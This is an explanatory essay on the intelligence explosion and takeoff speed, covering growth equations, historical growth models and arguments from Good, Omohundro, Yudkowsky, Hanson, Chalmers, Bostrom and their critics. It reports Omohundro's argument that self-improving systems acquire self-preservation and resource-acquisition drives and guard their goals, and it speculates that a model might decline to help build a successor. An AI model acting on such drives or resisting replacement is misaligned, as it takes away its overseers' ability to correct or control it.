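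The machine also faces logical obstacles. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine would have to pass over some useful rewrites. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out in 2013 that the machine also can't approve a successor simply because the successor will act only on proofs of the same kind, since such a formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

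Programmers can avoid all this by testing changes instead, as Zhang and colleagues did with the Darwin Gödel Machine. But a program may pass the tests without having improved.

### Omohundro's argument about goals

Good had worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a general account of what self-improving systems would change about themselves. He assumed that such a system has goals and can predict the effects of altering itself, and concluded that it would choose alterations that serve its current goals.

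A self-improving system should therefore remove inconsistent preferences. If it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, it would pay a little for each swap and end up back where it started with less money. Omohundro concluded that self-improving systems would come to resemble the rational agents of economic theory, which maximise expected utility. He derived four drives from this conclusion: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. A system would also protect its utility function, because a successor with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones.

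This gives a seed AI a reason to take the hardware steps in Yudkowsky's account, since nearly any goal is easier to reach with more computers. It doesn't show that improvements will be available, and it applies most clearly to a system with stable goals and an accurate model of itself.

### What changes with trained networks?

Engineers at the companies that build today's leading AI systems write a training program rather than writing out a mind in code. The program repeatedly adjusts the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the network performs well on an enormous amount of text and other data. A network can have hundreds of billions of weights. Anyone with the file that stores them can read every number, but researchers can explain what only a small part of the network does. The network cannot look up the reason for a weight either, because no designer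 chose its value.

Supporters of seed AI saw this as a handicap. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a wiki page on the Alignment Forum, says that neural networks would have a harder time improving themselves because nobody designed them for that purpose. This is right about direct rewriting, but a model can also help to write the training program and the tools around the model, which are ordinary readable code. It can help to prepare training data and run experiments too, and the company then trains a new network. This process is closer to Good's machine that designs a better machine than to an AI that edits itself.

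Der Spiegel (2026) reported that humans still choose what the AI should improve, and that models judge their own results so poorly that the self-improvement loop could stop. It also quoted the AI company Anthropic as saying that recursively self-improving systems did not exist yet but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared".

The feedback loop still works without readable code, because a laboratory can try many changes, measure the results and keep what works without knowing why. The threshold still applies too, but k now describes a whole laboratory, including its staff, models and computers. The sequence from minor helper to main contributor also still applies, although a commenter on *FAI FAQ draft* objected to the idea of a sudden handover. He wrote that people have not designed computers on their own for decades, and that the machine's share of the work simply keeps growing.

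Yudkowsky was also right that programming would suit AI. In 1999 he called source code "the ancestral savannah of computer-based intelligence", and programming is now one of the things language models do best. Training on a great deal of code was enough, and they did not need a purpose-built sense for it.

The claim that a seed AI would improve itself quickly is now weaker. A seed AI could test an edit to its own code in minutes, but a loop that has to wait for a new model, like AlphaEvolve's, takes months. Changes to a model's tools, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, take effect sooner but don't change its weights. The argument that the human level is nothing special is also somewhat weaker, since there is reason to expect networks that learn from human writing to end up near the level of the people who wrote it. Training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers can take them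 further.

Omohundro's argument is the hardest to apply to trained neural networks. It is unclear how far they have stable goals. A network that did have stable goals could not check whether a successor shared them by reading the successor's weights, so by his reasoning it might have grounds not to help build one.

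## How sudden is a sudden takeoff?

Suppose that an AI follows each improvement with 1.1 more, on average, and that every round takes the same time. Its improvements then grow exponentially. They never become infinite, and no single day stands out. If each round is also shorter than the last by a fixed proportion, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. People have described both of these curves as a spike, along with two others. All four can look alike on a chart, but their percentage growth rates differ:

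| Shape | Percentage growth per year | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve | Constant | Grows without limit, but is finite at every date |
| Finite-time singularity | Rises faster and faster | Infinite at a definite date |
| Jump to a faster mode | Constant, then constant at a higher rate | Finite at every date, but far steeper after the jump |
| S-curve | Falls from the start, slowly at first | Levels off at a ceiling |

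We can't reliably judge what shape a growth curve has from how steep it is. An S-curve, for example, is steepest at its midpoint, where its percentage growth rate has already fallen to half its starting value. Knowing the shape also isn't enough to judge how sudden the change would be. An exponential curve that doubles every two weeks grows 67-million-fold in a year, while a finite-time singularity due in ten thousand years would make no difference to anyone now alive.

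### Why an exponential curve has no knee

If a quantity doubles every two years, moving two years along its curve has the same effect as multiplying every value by two. Any stretch of the curve is therefore a scaled copy of any other that covers the same length of time, and none has a bend that the others lack.

The apparent bend in an exponential curve comes from how the chart is scaled. People usually choose the vertical scale so that the last value reaches the top. The curve then passes a tenth of the chart's height 3.3 doublings before the right-hand edge, which is 6.6 years for a quantity that doubles every two years. Such a quantity seems to take off around 1993 on a chart that ends in 2000, but around 2033 on one that ends in 2040, where the 1990s look flat. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps upward stand for equal multiplications, the curve is a straight line.

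### The growth equation

A simple equation covers most of these cases. Let I be the level of whatever drives its own growth, such as intelligence, technology or economic output. Then

dI/dt = k I^p

The left side is the rate at which I grows. The constant k scales that rate (it is unrelated to the k of a chain reaction), and p measures how strongly the current level of I feeds back into its growth. If p is 0, there is no feedback and I rises by the same amount every year. If p is 1, doubling I doubles the yearly gain, so the percentage growth rate stays constant. If p is 2, doubling I quadruples the yearly gain, so the percentage growth rate doubles too.

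To solve the equation, move everything that contains I to one side, which gives I^(−p) dI = k dt, and integrate from a starting level I₀ at time zero. For p = 1 the result is

I(t) = I₀ e^(kt)

which is exponential growth. For any other p it is

I(t)^(1−p) = I₀^(1−p) + (1 − p) k t

When p is below 1, the right side rises steadily and I grows like a power of time, for example like t² when p is 1/2. When p is above 1, the term (1 − p) is negative, so the right side shrinks. It reaches zero at

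t* = 1 / ((p − 1) k I₀^(p−1))

The left side is now I raised to a negative power, which approaches zero only as I goes to infinity. So I reaches infinity at a finite date, t*.

In the table, every curve starts at 1 and grows at first by 1% a year.

| Years | p = 0 | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 90 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 99 | 1.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
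| 100 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

Although the mathematical boundary at p = 1 is sharp, it is hard to locate in data. With p at 1.1 and the same start, I takes a thousand years to reach infinity, and after fifty years it is 1.67, compared with 1.65 on the exponential curve. No real measurements of technology are good enough to detect that difference. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, as in Kurzweil's double exponential, where the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

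Whether p is above or below 1 for intelligence depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, which the equation takes as given.

### Yudkowsky's doubling series

In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky applied this kind of feedback to computer speed. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, quotes the argument and traces it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Computing speed doubles every two years. Suppose that AIs equal to human engineers take over the design work and run on the computers they design. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one calendar year, and the one after that takes six months:

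2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

After ten doublings, the AIs think about a thousand times as fast as at the start. The time remaining is 1.4 days at that point and two minutes after twenty doublings.

In this series the AIs get faster computers only when a whole doubling is complete. If they benefit from every small gain at once, the feedback is the same but has no delay, and their speed follows the growth equation with p = 2. Speed doubles in two years of the AIs' own time, so k is (ln 2)/2, and speed becomes infinite after 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years. The first doubling takes only 1.44 years, because the AIs speed up while they are working on it. If k is set so that the first doubling takes two full years, speed becomes infinite after four years, as in the series.

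Yudkowsky extended hardware trends to predict a singularity in 2021. Chalmers thought this a poor method because he expected software to be the bottleneck. He also pointed out that known physics rules out an infinite series of doublings, though speed and intelligence might still rise far beyond the human level before levelling off in an S-curve.

Eugene Leitl (1996), writing on a mailing list in November, rejected the starting assumption that computer power was doubling every two years. He did so on the grounds that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, was hardly rising.

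A more general problem is that some steps do not get shorter when the designers think faster. Suppose that manufacturing a new chip always takes three months, whoever designed it. The doublings then take 2.25 years, 1.25 years, nine months, six months and so on, with the interval approaching three months. This one fixed delay is enough to prevent a finite-time singularity, and growth instead becomes exponential, with a doubling time of about three months. The jump to this faster mode of growth would still be very sudden by historical standards.

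Yudkowsky later abandoned the argument, and on his website he calls everything he wrote in 2002 or before "completely obsolete". In his 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he asked how much chip progress would slow if Intel's engineers had only the computers of 1998. He thought it would be badly wrong to expect progress, measured in transistors added per year, to fall back to its 1998 level. But the engineers were people using computers, while an AI runs on them, so the thought experiment is little guide to AIs whose own thinking speeds up.

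### Von Foerster's doomsday

The most famous finite-time singularity is a formula for human population. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois argued that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate. A larger population might therefore support faster growth instead of running into scarcity. As Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, explains, they fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and the best fit was close to p = 2. With t as the year, it gives

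population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero on Friday 13 November 2026. The day of the week was presumably chosen as a joke, since the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. Each doubling takes about half the remaining time, as in Yudkowsky's series.

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
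|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For decades, the actual population exceeded the formula's prediction. The American cyberneticist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in Science in 1987, and Willms found that this was still true in 1994, roughly halfway between the formula's publication and its predicted doomsday. Population fell behind very soon afterward and was about 10% below the prediction by 2000. *End of the world in 2026?* accordingly dates the departure from the formula to around 2000.

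The slowdown showed up earlier in the growth rate. The rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the formula gave only 1.7%. It then fell while the formula's rate kept rising, and the two crossed in the mid-1970s. Population stayed above the formula's figure for another twenty years only because it had already built up a lead. The growth rate is therefore a better early sign that a spike is ending, since the total can stay on its predicted path long after the feedback has weakened.

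On 7 October 2026, 37 days before doomsday, the formula gave about 1.7 trillion people. There were about 8.3 billion.

The feedback weakened mainly because women in most of the world began to have fewer children, not because the world ran out of food. The formula had fitted nearly two thousand years of data, but it failed when people's behaviour changed in a way the data did not contain, and every model of this kind could fail in the same way. The formula's failure does not show that economic output or technology must slow down too, since both can grow without more people.

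### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson thought history was better described as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, separated by changes to a much faster rate. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, which he posted to a mailing list in June 1998, he wrote that within about fifty years the world economy might move to a faster growth rate, with a doubling time between one month and four years.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, worked this out with estimates of world output going back two million years. For most of that time people lived near subsistence, so the estimates follow population. Hanson preferred a version of the model in which an old mode and a new one can blend gradually or replace each other abruptly:

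| Mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years |

The date for industry looks far too late because, in this model, a new mode affects growth long before it outweighs the old one, and the change from farming to industry has been very gradual. In a simpler version, which adds exponential curves together, industry has a doubling time of 15 years and dominates from 1903, but it follows a mode that is harder to interpret, with a doubling time of 58 years. Hanson used rounder figures in later writing. *The Great Cycle Rule*, for example, gives doubling times of 250,000, 1,000 and 15 years.

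In Hanson's preferred version, the farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. If the next jump is similar in size, the economy will double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson illustrated this with a new growth mode that is just starting to be noticeable in 2041. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it had between two million BC and 2040. He suggested that a mode might start only once the economy reaches a certain size or density, or once a key technology exists, such as computers that replace most human labour.

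The extrapolation rests on only two transitions between economic modes, or three if one counts the growth of animal brains before humans, as Hanson did. His estimates of the date were much less consistent than his estimates of the speed. Depending on which regularity he assumed, the date ranged from 1976, which had already passed, to 2120. The December 2000 version of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

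He tested the model on past data. Given only the data up to 1900, the simpler version predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, but it has since overestimated growth. Its parameters imply that world output should have doubled in about 13 years in the early twenty-first century, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19.

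Hanson's modes fitted the record with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best single curve with a finite-time singularity, which reached infinity in 2004. The modes have more adjustable parameters, which helps any model fit, but the difference in error is large.

### Roodman's random histories

Twenty years later, David Roodman returned to the single curve and added chance to it in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He modelled world output from 10,000 BC, when he put it at $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars (four million people at $400 each), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. In his model, growth tends to speed up as output rises, but random shocks can delay that acceleration or bring it forward, as plagues and wars have done.

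Roodman fitted the model to the record and then ran it forward ten thousand times from 2019. The median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Within the model, which assumes that the same feedback continues to work, the chance that output would never become infinite was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Roodman did not believe in infinite output, and he had hoped that adding randomness would make it merely possible in the model instead of inevitable.

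Roodman's model fits the data well overall. He repeatedly fitted it to the data before a given date and checked whether the next value was surprising. But the values for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, and the four values since 1990 were all low. So growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past, as one would expect from Hanson's account, and recent growth has been slower and steadier than Roodman's model predicts from earlier history.

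Ordinary economics can produce the same feedback as the model, so the model is more than a curve drawn through points. Roodman's example is an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In one generation, it reinvests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows by 4 units, from 2 to 6, and output rises from 4 to 36.

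In the growth equation, this economy has p = 1.5. Output is the product of technology and the other inputs, and if they grow together, each is the square root of output. If technology stayed fixed, p would be 1 and growth would be only exponential. Robert Solow's standard model avoids an explosion by treating technology as improving at a constant rate, whatever the economy spends on research. That assumption leaves out the fact that rich societies do more research.

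Roodman gave several reasons why growth would not become infinite. New ideas take time to spread, but in the equations every gain reaches everyone at once. Growth might also use up natural resources. When he added resources to the model, the explosion in growth turned into a collapse. He concluded that the long-run path is unstable and that AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion.

People draw opposite conclusions from the history of economic growth because it has accelerated over the past two thousand years as a whole but not over the last fifty. Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, listed the doubling times of world output in *Hyperbolic growth*. Since AD 0, successive doublings have taken about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, with the last ending in 1975. The next took 20 years, and growth has not sped up since.

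Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, offered an explanation for both the long acceleration in growth and the steady growth that followed. For most of history, more output meant more people, and more people meant more ideas, which raised output further. That loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. In Davidson's account, this is why output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years. Machines that could replace workers and researchers would restore the loop, because an economy can build more of them as it grows. Davidson called growth explosive if it exceeds 30% a year, enough to double output in about 2.6 years. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Roodman's model gives even odds of reaching that rate by 2043.

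Some evidence also suggests that recent growth is slower than exponential. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) studied total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Across many countries and periods, they found that it rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages, so p is close to 0. Productivity is not the same as output, and their result describes economies in which people do the research. But it is evidence against the idea that present trends show a spike approaching.

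The ancient data may not settle much. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, one modeller of long-run growth called it "so bad" that advanced mathematics may give no more insight than verbal argument.

### Does fast computing make a fast economy?

Computers have improved far faster than anything else in the economy, but how much this raises total growth depends on how much of the economy they affect. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, distinguished two outcomes of a thousandfold improvement in computers. Computers might do mostly what they already do, at almost no cost, in which case their contribution to growth would fade. Or digital methods might take over a growing part of production, as they had in photography and music, and the sectors they took over would then share the computers' rapid growth.

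How much fast progress in computing speeds up the whole economy depends on computing's share of spending. Suppose computing output grows by 41% a year, which doubles it every two years, while everything else grows by 2%. If computing makes up 5% of spending, the whole economy grows by about 4%. If its share falls to 1% because computing has become so cheap, growth drops to 2.4%. If its share rises to half, growth is more than 21%.

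The economist William Nordhaus proposed a set of tests for whether a singularity is approaching, first in a 2015 working paper and then in a 2021 journal article. On the demand side, he asked whether people spend a rising share of their income on the goods that computing makes cheap. On the supply side, he asked whether capital is replacing labour. If it is, owners of capital should receive a growing share of national income, and productivity growth should speed up. Most of the tests came out negative, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Capital's share had been rising, as an approaching singularity would require, but so slowly that the critical point would still be many decades away.

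These tests are better than looking for a bend in a curve, because they check for the mechanism. But they rely on economic statistics, which would register a new kind of machine only after firms had put it to work. Nordhaus's data also predate the current generation of AI.

### How long would it take?

In his 1993 paper, Vinge asked what the world would be like "a day or two" after the first superhuman mind woke up. The paper is often cited for very short takeoffs because of that phrase, but he did not say the whole change would be over by then. Still, he expected it to be faster than any previous technical revolution, and perhaps to come "in the blink of an eye". He called it an exponential runaway, and exponential growth, taken literally, never reaches infinity in a finite time. He also remarked that he does not necessarily see vertical asymptotes, the lines a curve approaches as it goes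 to infinity.

Broderick pictured the progress behind his Spike as a stack of S-curves rather than a single vertical curve, with each technology levelling off as the next one takes over. This is plausible, but it doesn't determine the overall shape of growth. If each technology improves performance tenfold and a new one arrives every ten years, overall growth is exponential. If each arrives in half the time of the one before, growth has a finite-time singularity. If each takes longer than the last, growth slows, and if no successor arrives, progress stops at the top of the latest S-curve.

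Max More, co-founder of the Extropians' magazine, said in a 2002 discussion with Kurzweil that he preferred to think of a "surge", a rapid rise into a posthuman era with no point past which the future is unforeseeable. A surge could have as large a final effect as a singularity, but people could follow it while it happened.

The terms hard and soft takeoff describe only how long the passage to superintelligence takes, not the shape of the curve. A hard takeoff, over days to months, would give governments and other laboratories little time to respond. A soft takeoff, over years or decades, would let them learn from the early systems and correct mistakes. Bostrom's 2014 book divided the range differently, into fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). Chalmers used "soon after" loosely, to mean within decades at each step of his argument, though he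 noted that some people expected the last step to take only days.

In *What about the Singularity?*, the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers illustrated the case for a hard takeoff with a story. His laboratory builds a human-level AI around noon one Friday, and everyone goes out to celebrate, leaving the computers on. Kuipers estimated that electronics are six to eight orders of magnitude faster than the brain. If the AI thought that much faster, it would have had about 8,000 to 800,000 years to think by nine on Monday morning. But Kuipers also noted that the brain does many orders of magnitude more things at once than any computer of the time. Making up for that would use much of the speed advantage, and the first human-level AI might use all the available computers just to think at a human pace.

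Duration is also hard to measure without agreed end points. An AI can be far better than people at mathematics and worse at running a shop, so two observers could date the start of a takeoff years apart. Christiano's 2018 test avoids this problem by using world output. He called a takeoff slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. He expected a slow takeoff because he thought very powerful AI should come before overwhelmingly powerful AI and should already speed up growth.

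Even in a "slow" takeoff, output that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, several times the present rate, and a one-year doubling might follow soon afterwards. A finite-time singularity can also count as slow. If p = 2 in the growth equation, each doubling takes half of the time remaining before the infinity. Output therefore doubles between eight and four years before the infinity, and the first one-year doubling begins only two years before it, after the four-year doubling has ended. The takeoff is fast by this test only when p is above 3. A jump to one of Hanson's modes could be slow or fast, depending on how long the changeover takes.

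The test measures effects on the economy, so it would miss an AI that became superintelligent in a laboratory before it had produced anything for sale.

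## Would each improvement make the next one easier?

In the growth equation, the outcome depends on p, and for intelligence p depends on whether improvements get harder to find faster than the minds looking for them get better. In his original inference, Good assumed that they would not. David Chalmers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom each tried to work out what would have to be true for a runaway.

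### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers set out the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. In his terms, AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises and a conclusion, each with the proviso that no "defeater" gets in the way:

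1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will soon follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, it will soon lead to AI++.
4. So superintelligence will arrive, and without a very long wait.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of energy or a decision to stop. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries, so the first premise is much easier to accept than most enthusiasts' forecasts.

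He supported the first premise with arguments from brain emulation and from the fact that evolution produced intelligence. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), which answered 26 commentaries, he gave the argument from evolution a secondary role, partly because of the selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom described.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Learning algorithms probably are extendible, so he expected AI+ to follow quickly if the first AI came from machine learning.

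The explosion depends on the third premise, which rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, intelligence is more than a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines keep improving forever, but none is ever more than about 21% above the starting level.

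Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, objected that shrinking gains of this kind reach a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined each step as having at least a fixed size. This is correct, but it leaves open whether a step of that size will always be available.

Chalmers's positive evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He observed that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can be the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. But Turing also had years of training and other people's mathematics to build on, and the example doesn't show what a designer far beyond Turing could add. Chalmers didn't need the thesis to hold without limit, though, since it would be enough if it held for one type of system over a hundred generations or so.

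A teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered a parody of the argument for an intelligence explosion. A superteacher would be better at teaching than any existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, superteachers could train even better ones, causing a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and because pupils' brains have limits. An AI designer, unlike a teacher, can at least change the brain of its successor.

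### What could stop it?

Chalmers sorted the possible obstacles into three groups. Structural obstacles include an upper limit on intelligence, diminishing returns, and the possibility that people are not quite able to build anything smarter than themselves. He considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of these.

Correlation obstacles arise if the ability that grows explosively is not one that matters much. Chalmers showed that his argument needs only some ability, such as programming, that systems can use to build other systems with more of it, rather than a single quantity called intelligence. Other abilities then grow to the extent that they correlate with programming, which scientific ability might do but wisdom might not.

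Manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, are anything that stops systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones. Chalmers thought that a lack of motivation, or deliberate prevention, was the most likely reason for a singularity not to happen. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not try it, because another country might then build the AI first.

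He also argued that even if returns diminish and minds cannot get much cleverer, they can still get faster and more numerous. A system that did in one second what took the Manhattan Project's hundreds of scientists years would be far beyond us, whatever its intelligence score.

### Yudkowsky on reinvested thought

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky treated the problem as one of investment. An AI can use its thinking to get larger, faster or better-designed minds, which then do more thinking. He called the gains from this process the returns on cognitive reinvestment, and described what might follow from different levels of return.

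Low returns would lead to an "intelligence fizzle". In many search problems, each equal step in performance requires multiplying the computing power, so the return is only the natural logarithm of the work done. A million units of work would then produce about 14 units of improvement. Adding those 14 to the next million would raise the next return by one part in a million. If returns were this low, millions of copies of John von Neumann would achieve little more than a single copy.

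If returns are just high enough to sustain growth, the result is "combustion", in which AIs gradually take over more of the world's thinking and growth speeds up at a pace that gives people some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Robin Hanson. If returns are high and arrive quickly, the result is an explosion.

The delay before a gain can be reinvested matters as much as its size. Yudkowsky noted that a 100-fold return after a year is far worse than a 0.1% return every hour. The hourly return compounds to about 6,300-fold in a year. This is why the AI in his account of a takeoff starts by improving its own code.

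His main evidence for high returns was human evolution. Modern humans did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, as one might expect if each step had been far harder than the last. Brains also grew, even though the human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Selection would have favored other uses of that energy if extra neurons had brought smaller and smaller benefits. Better brain design seems to have increased the benefit of a larger brain.

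This is evidence against the fizzle, but it doesn't show that an explosion would follow. Natural selection favours traits that leave more surviving offspring, and a slightly cleverer ape could gain a lot by outwitting its neighbours without being much better at solving new problems. The fossil record also contains only a few steps, and Yudkowsky called his short version of the comparison "incredibly oversimplified".

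Yudkowsky's dispute with Hanson was partly about method. Hanson preferred the outside view, which predicts a new case from measured trends in similar past cases. Yudkowsky appealed to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that an observed relationship can break down when the behaviour behind it changes. Past trends all come from researchers with unchanged brains, so Yudkowsky did not expect the trends to hold if the researchers themselves changed. Hanson objected that the abstractions Yudkowsky used instead had never been tested. The argument has been hard to settle because both objections are right.

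### Bostrom's recalcitrance

Bostrom's 2014 book put the same problem into one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If an AI supplies all the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence, its intelligence grows linearly.

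Bostrom expected optimisation power, the effort put into improving an AI, to increase greatly, first because people would rush to invest in a promising project, and then because the AI would do most of that work itself. He also argued that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the AI, might be low near the human level. A new AI might quickly read everything on the internet or be given much more hardware, or a single missing insight might complete a nearly finished design.

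Commenters on *Superintelligence 6*, a LessWrong reading-group page about this chapter, found the case weak. One pointed out that developers would probably have used cheap hardware and available text on the way to human-level AI, leaving little of either to add later. This has proved a good objection, since companies train language models on enormous amounts of text from the start. Another argued that projects often receive more effort without coming to rival the rest of the world's research.

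The equation doesn't settle whether each improvement would make the next one easier, because it puts no limits on recalcitrance. One of Bostrom's example curves reaches infinity after 18 months, but MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes his caution that the equations are "intended for illustration only".

### The complexity brake

In "The Singularity Isn't Near", published in October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that science runs into a "complexity brake". The further researchers get into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to understand it, so progress slows.

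AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lays out the argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. The software would have to come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. According to the argument, understanding the brain in enough detail by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science, because researchers still understand little of how it works.

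In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only a 2001 essay and had not addressed the arguments in Kurzweil's book. He argued that the brain's design must be much simpler than its wiring. The human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, and he attributed roughly half of that to the brain, so he concluded that the brain must repeat the same patterns many times. He added that reproducing what a pancreas does doesn't require modeling every part of every cell in it.

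The genome figure is a poor guide to how hard it is to work out what the genome builds. Even with a complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*'s nervous system, biologists have not been able to reproduce all of its behaviour. But companies have since made a great deal of progress in AI by training neural networks, with little help from brain science, so the complexity brake has slowed AI less than Allen and Greaves expected.

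AI research also accumulates specialised knowledge, which could still slow runaway improvement. But a company can copy a trained AI along with everything it has learned, whereas a human specialist spends decades learning a narrow field and then retires.

Kurzweil once gave Yudkowsky a surprising answer on this point. Yudkowsky had asked why his chart showed computing power growing at the same old pace even after computers were a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence was what would keep the trend going. That amounts to saying that chips get harder to improve at just the rate at which the designers get better, and there is no obvious reason why the two should match so exactly. (It was an off-the-cuff reply, and he may have changed his mind since.)

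### Modis's S-curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, argued in "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen" (2012) that natural growth follows S-curves, so an exponential trend is the early part of an S-curve. He had earlier fitted such a curve to milestones in the history of the universe and concluded that the rate of change had already reached its maximum.

He was surely right that growth ends somewhere, but the ceiling is hard to estimate from data collected well below it. On a simple S-curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. If the ceiling is a hundred times the present level, the rate has so far fallen by 1% of its starting value. If it is a thousand times the present level, the rate has fallen by 0.1%. No historical series is accurate enough to distinguish between the two cases, least of all a list of milestones, which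 depends on someone's judgment about what to include.

Physical limits seem to leave a lot of room for improvement. Neural signals travel far more slowly than light, and Yudkowsky estimated that each neural operation gives off around a million times the minimum heat that physics requires. If progress followed an S-curve that flattened only near those limits, it would look like an explosion to anyone living through it.

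### Walsh's six objections

The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh collected six objections in "The Singularity May Never Be Near" (2016). One is Vinge's own point that speeding up a dog's mind would still leave it a dog's mind. Another is that physics may limit intelligence. Chalmers had answered that objection by arguing that evolution is unlikely to have stopped just short of the limit.

Walsh also thought that singularity arguments treat the human level of intelligence as special, when it is only the level we happen to be at. Chalmers's argument requires a level at which designers can build something better than themselves, but this need not be the human level. He allowed that it could be lower. It could also be higher, in which case human-level AI would not start a series of improvements.

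A fourth objection is that a system can get better at a task without getting better at improving itself. A program that gets better at translating French does not get better at designing translation programs. This is true of most software, and it explains why steady progress on many tasks has not led to runaway improvement. The objection is much weaker for a system whose task is AI research.

Walsh's fifth objection is diminishing returns. Ramez Naam worked out an example in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can design a mind √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 40%. That mind's successor is only 19% more intelligent. The gains keep shrinking, and the series levels off at double the first AI's intelligence.

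(Gwern quotes another version, in which the AI could build only a mind 70% as intelligent as itself. That cannot be right on Naam's own assumptions, because a team half as intelligent had just built the AI.)

Naam's series ends because he gave each generation the same amount of time and had it start again from nothing. If the AIs instead build on earlier work, intelligence rises linearly without limit under the same square law. If their number also grows with their intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially. So a steep rise in difficulty rules out a runaway only when research effort doesn't keep up.

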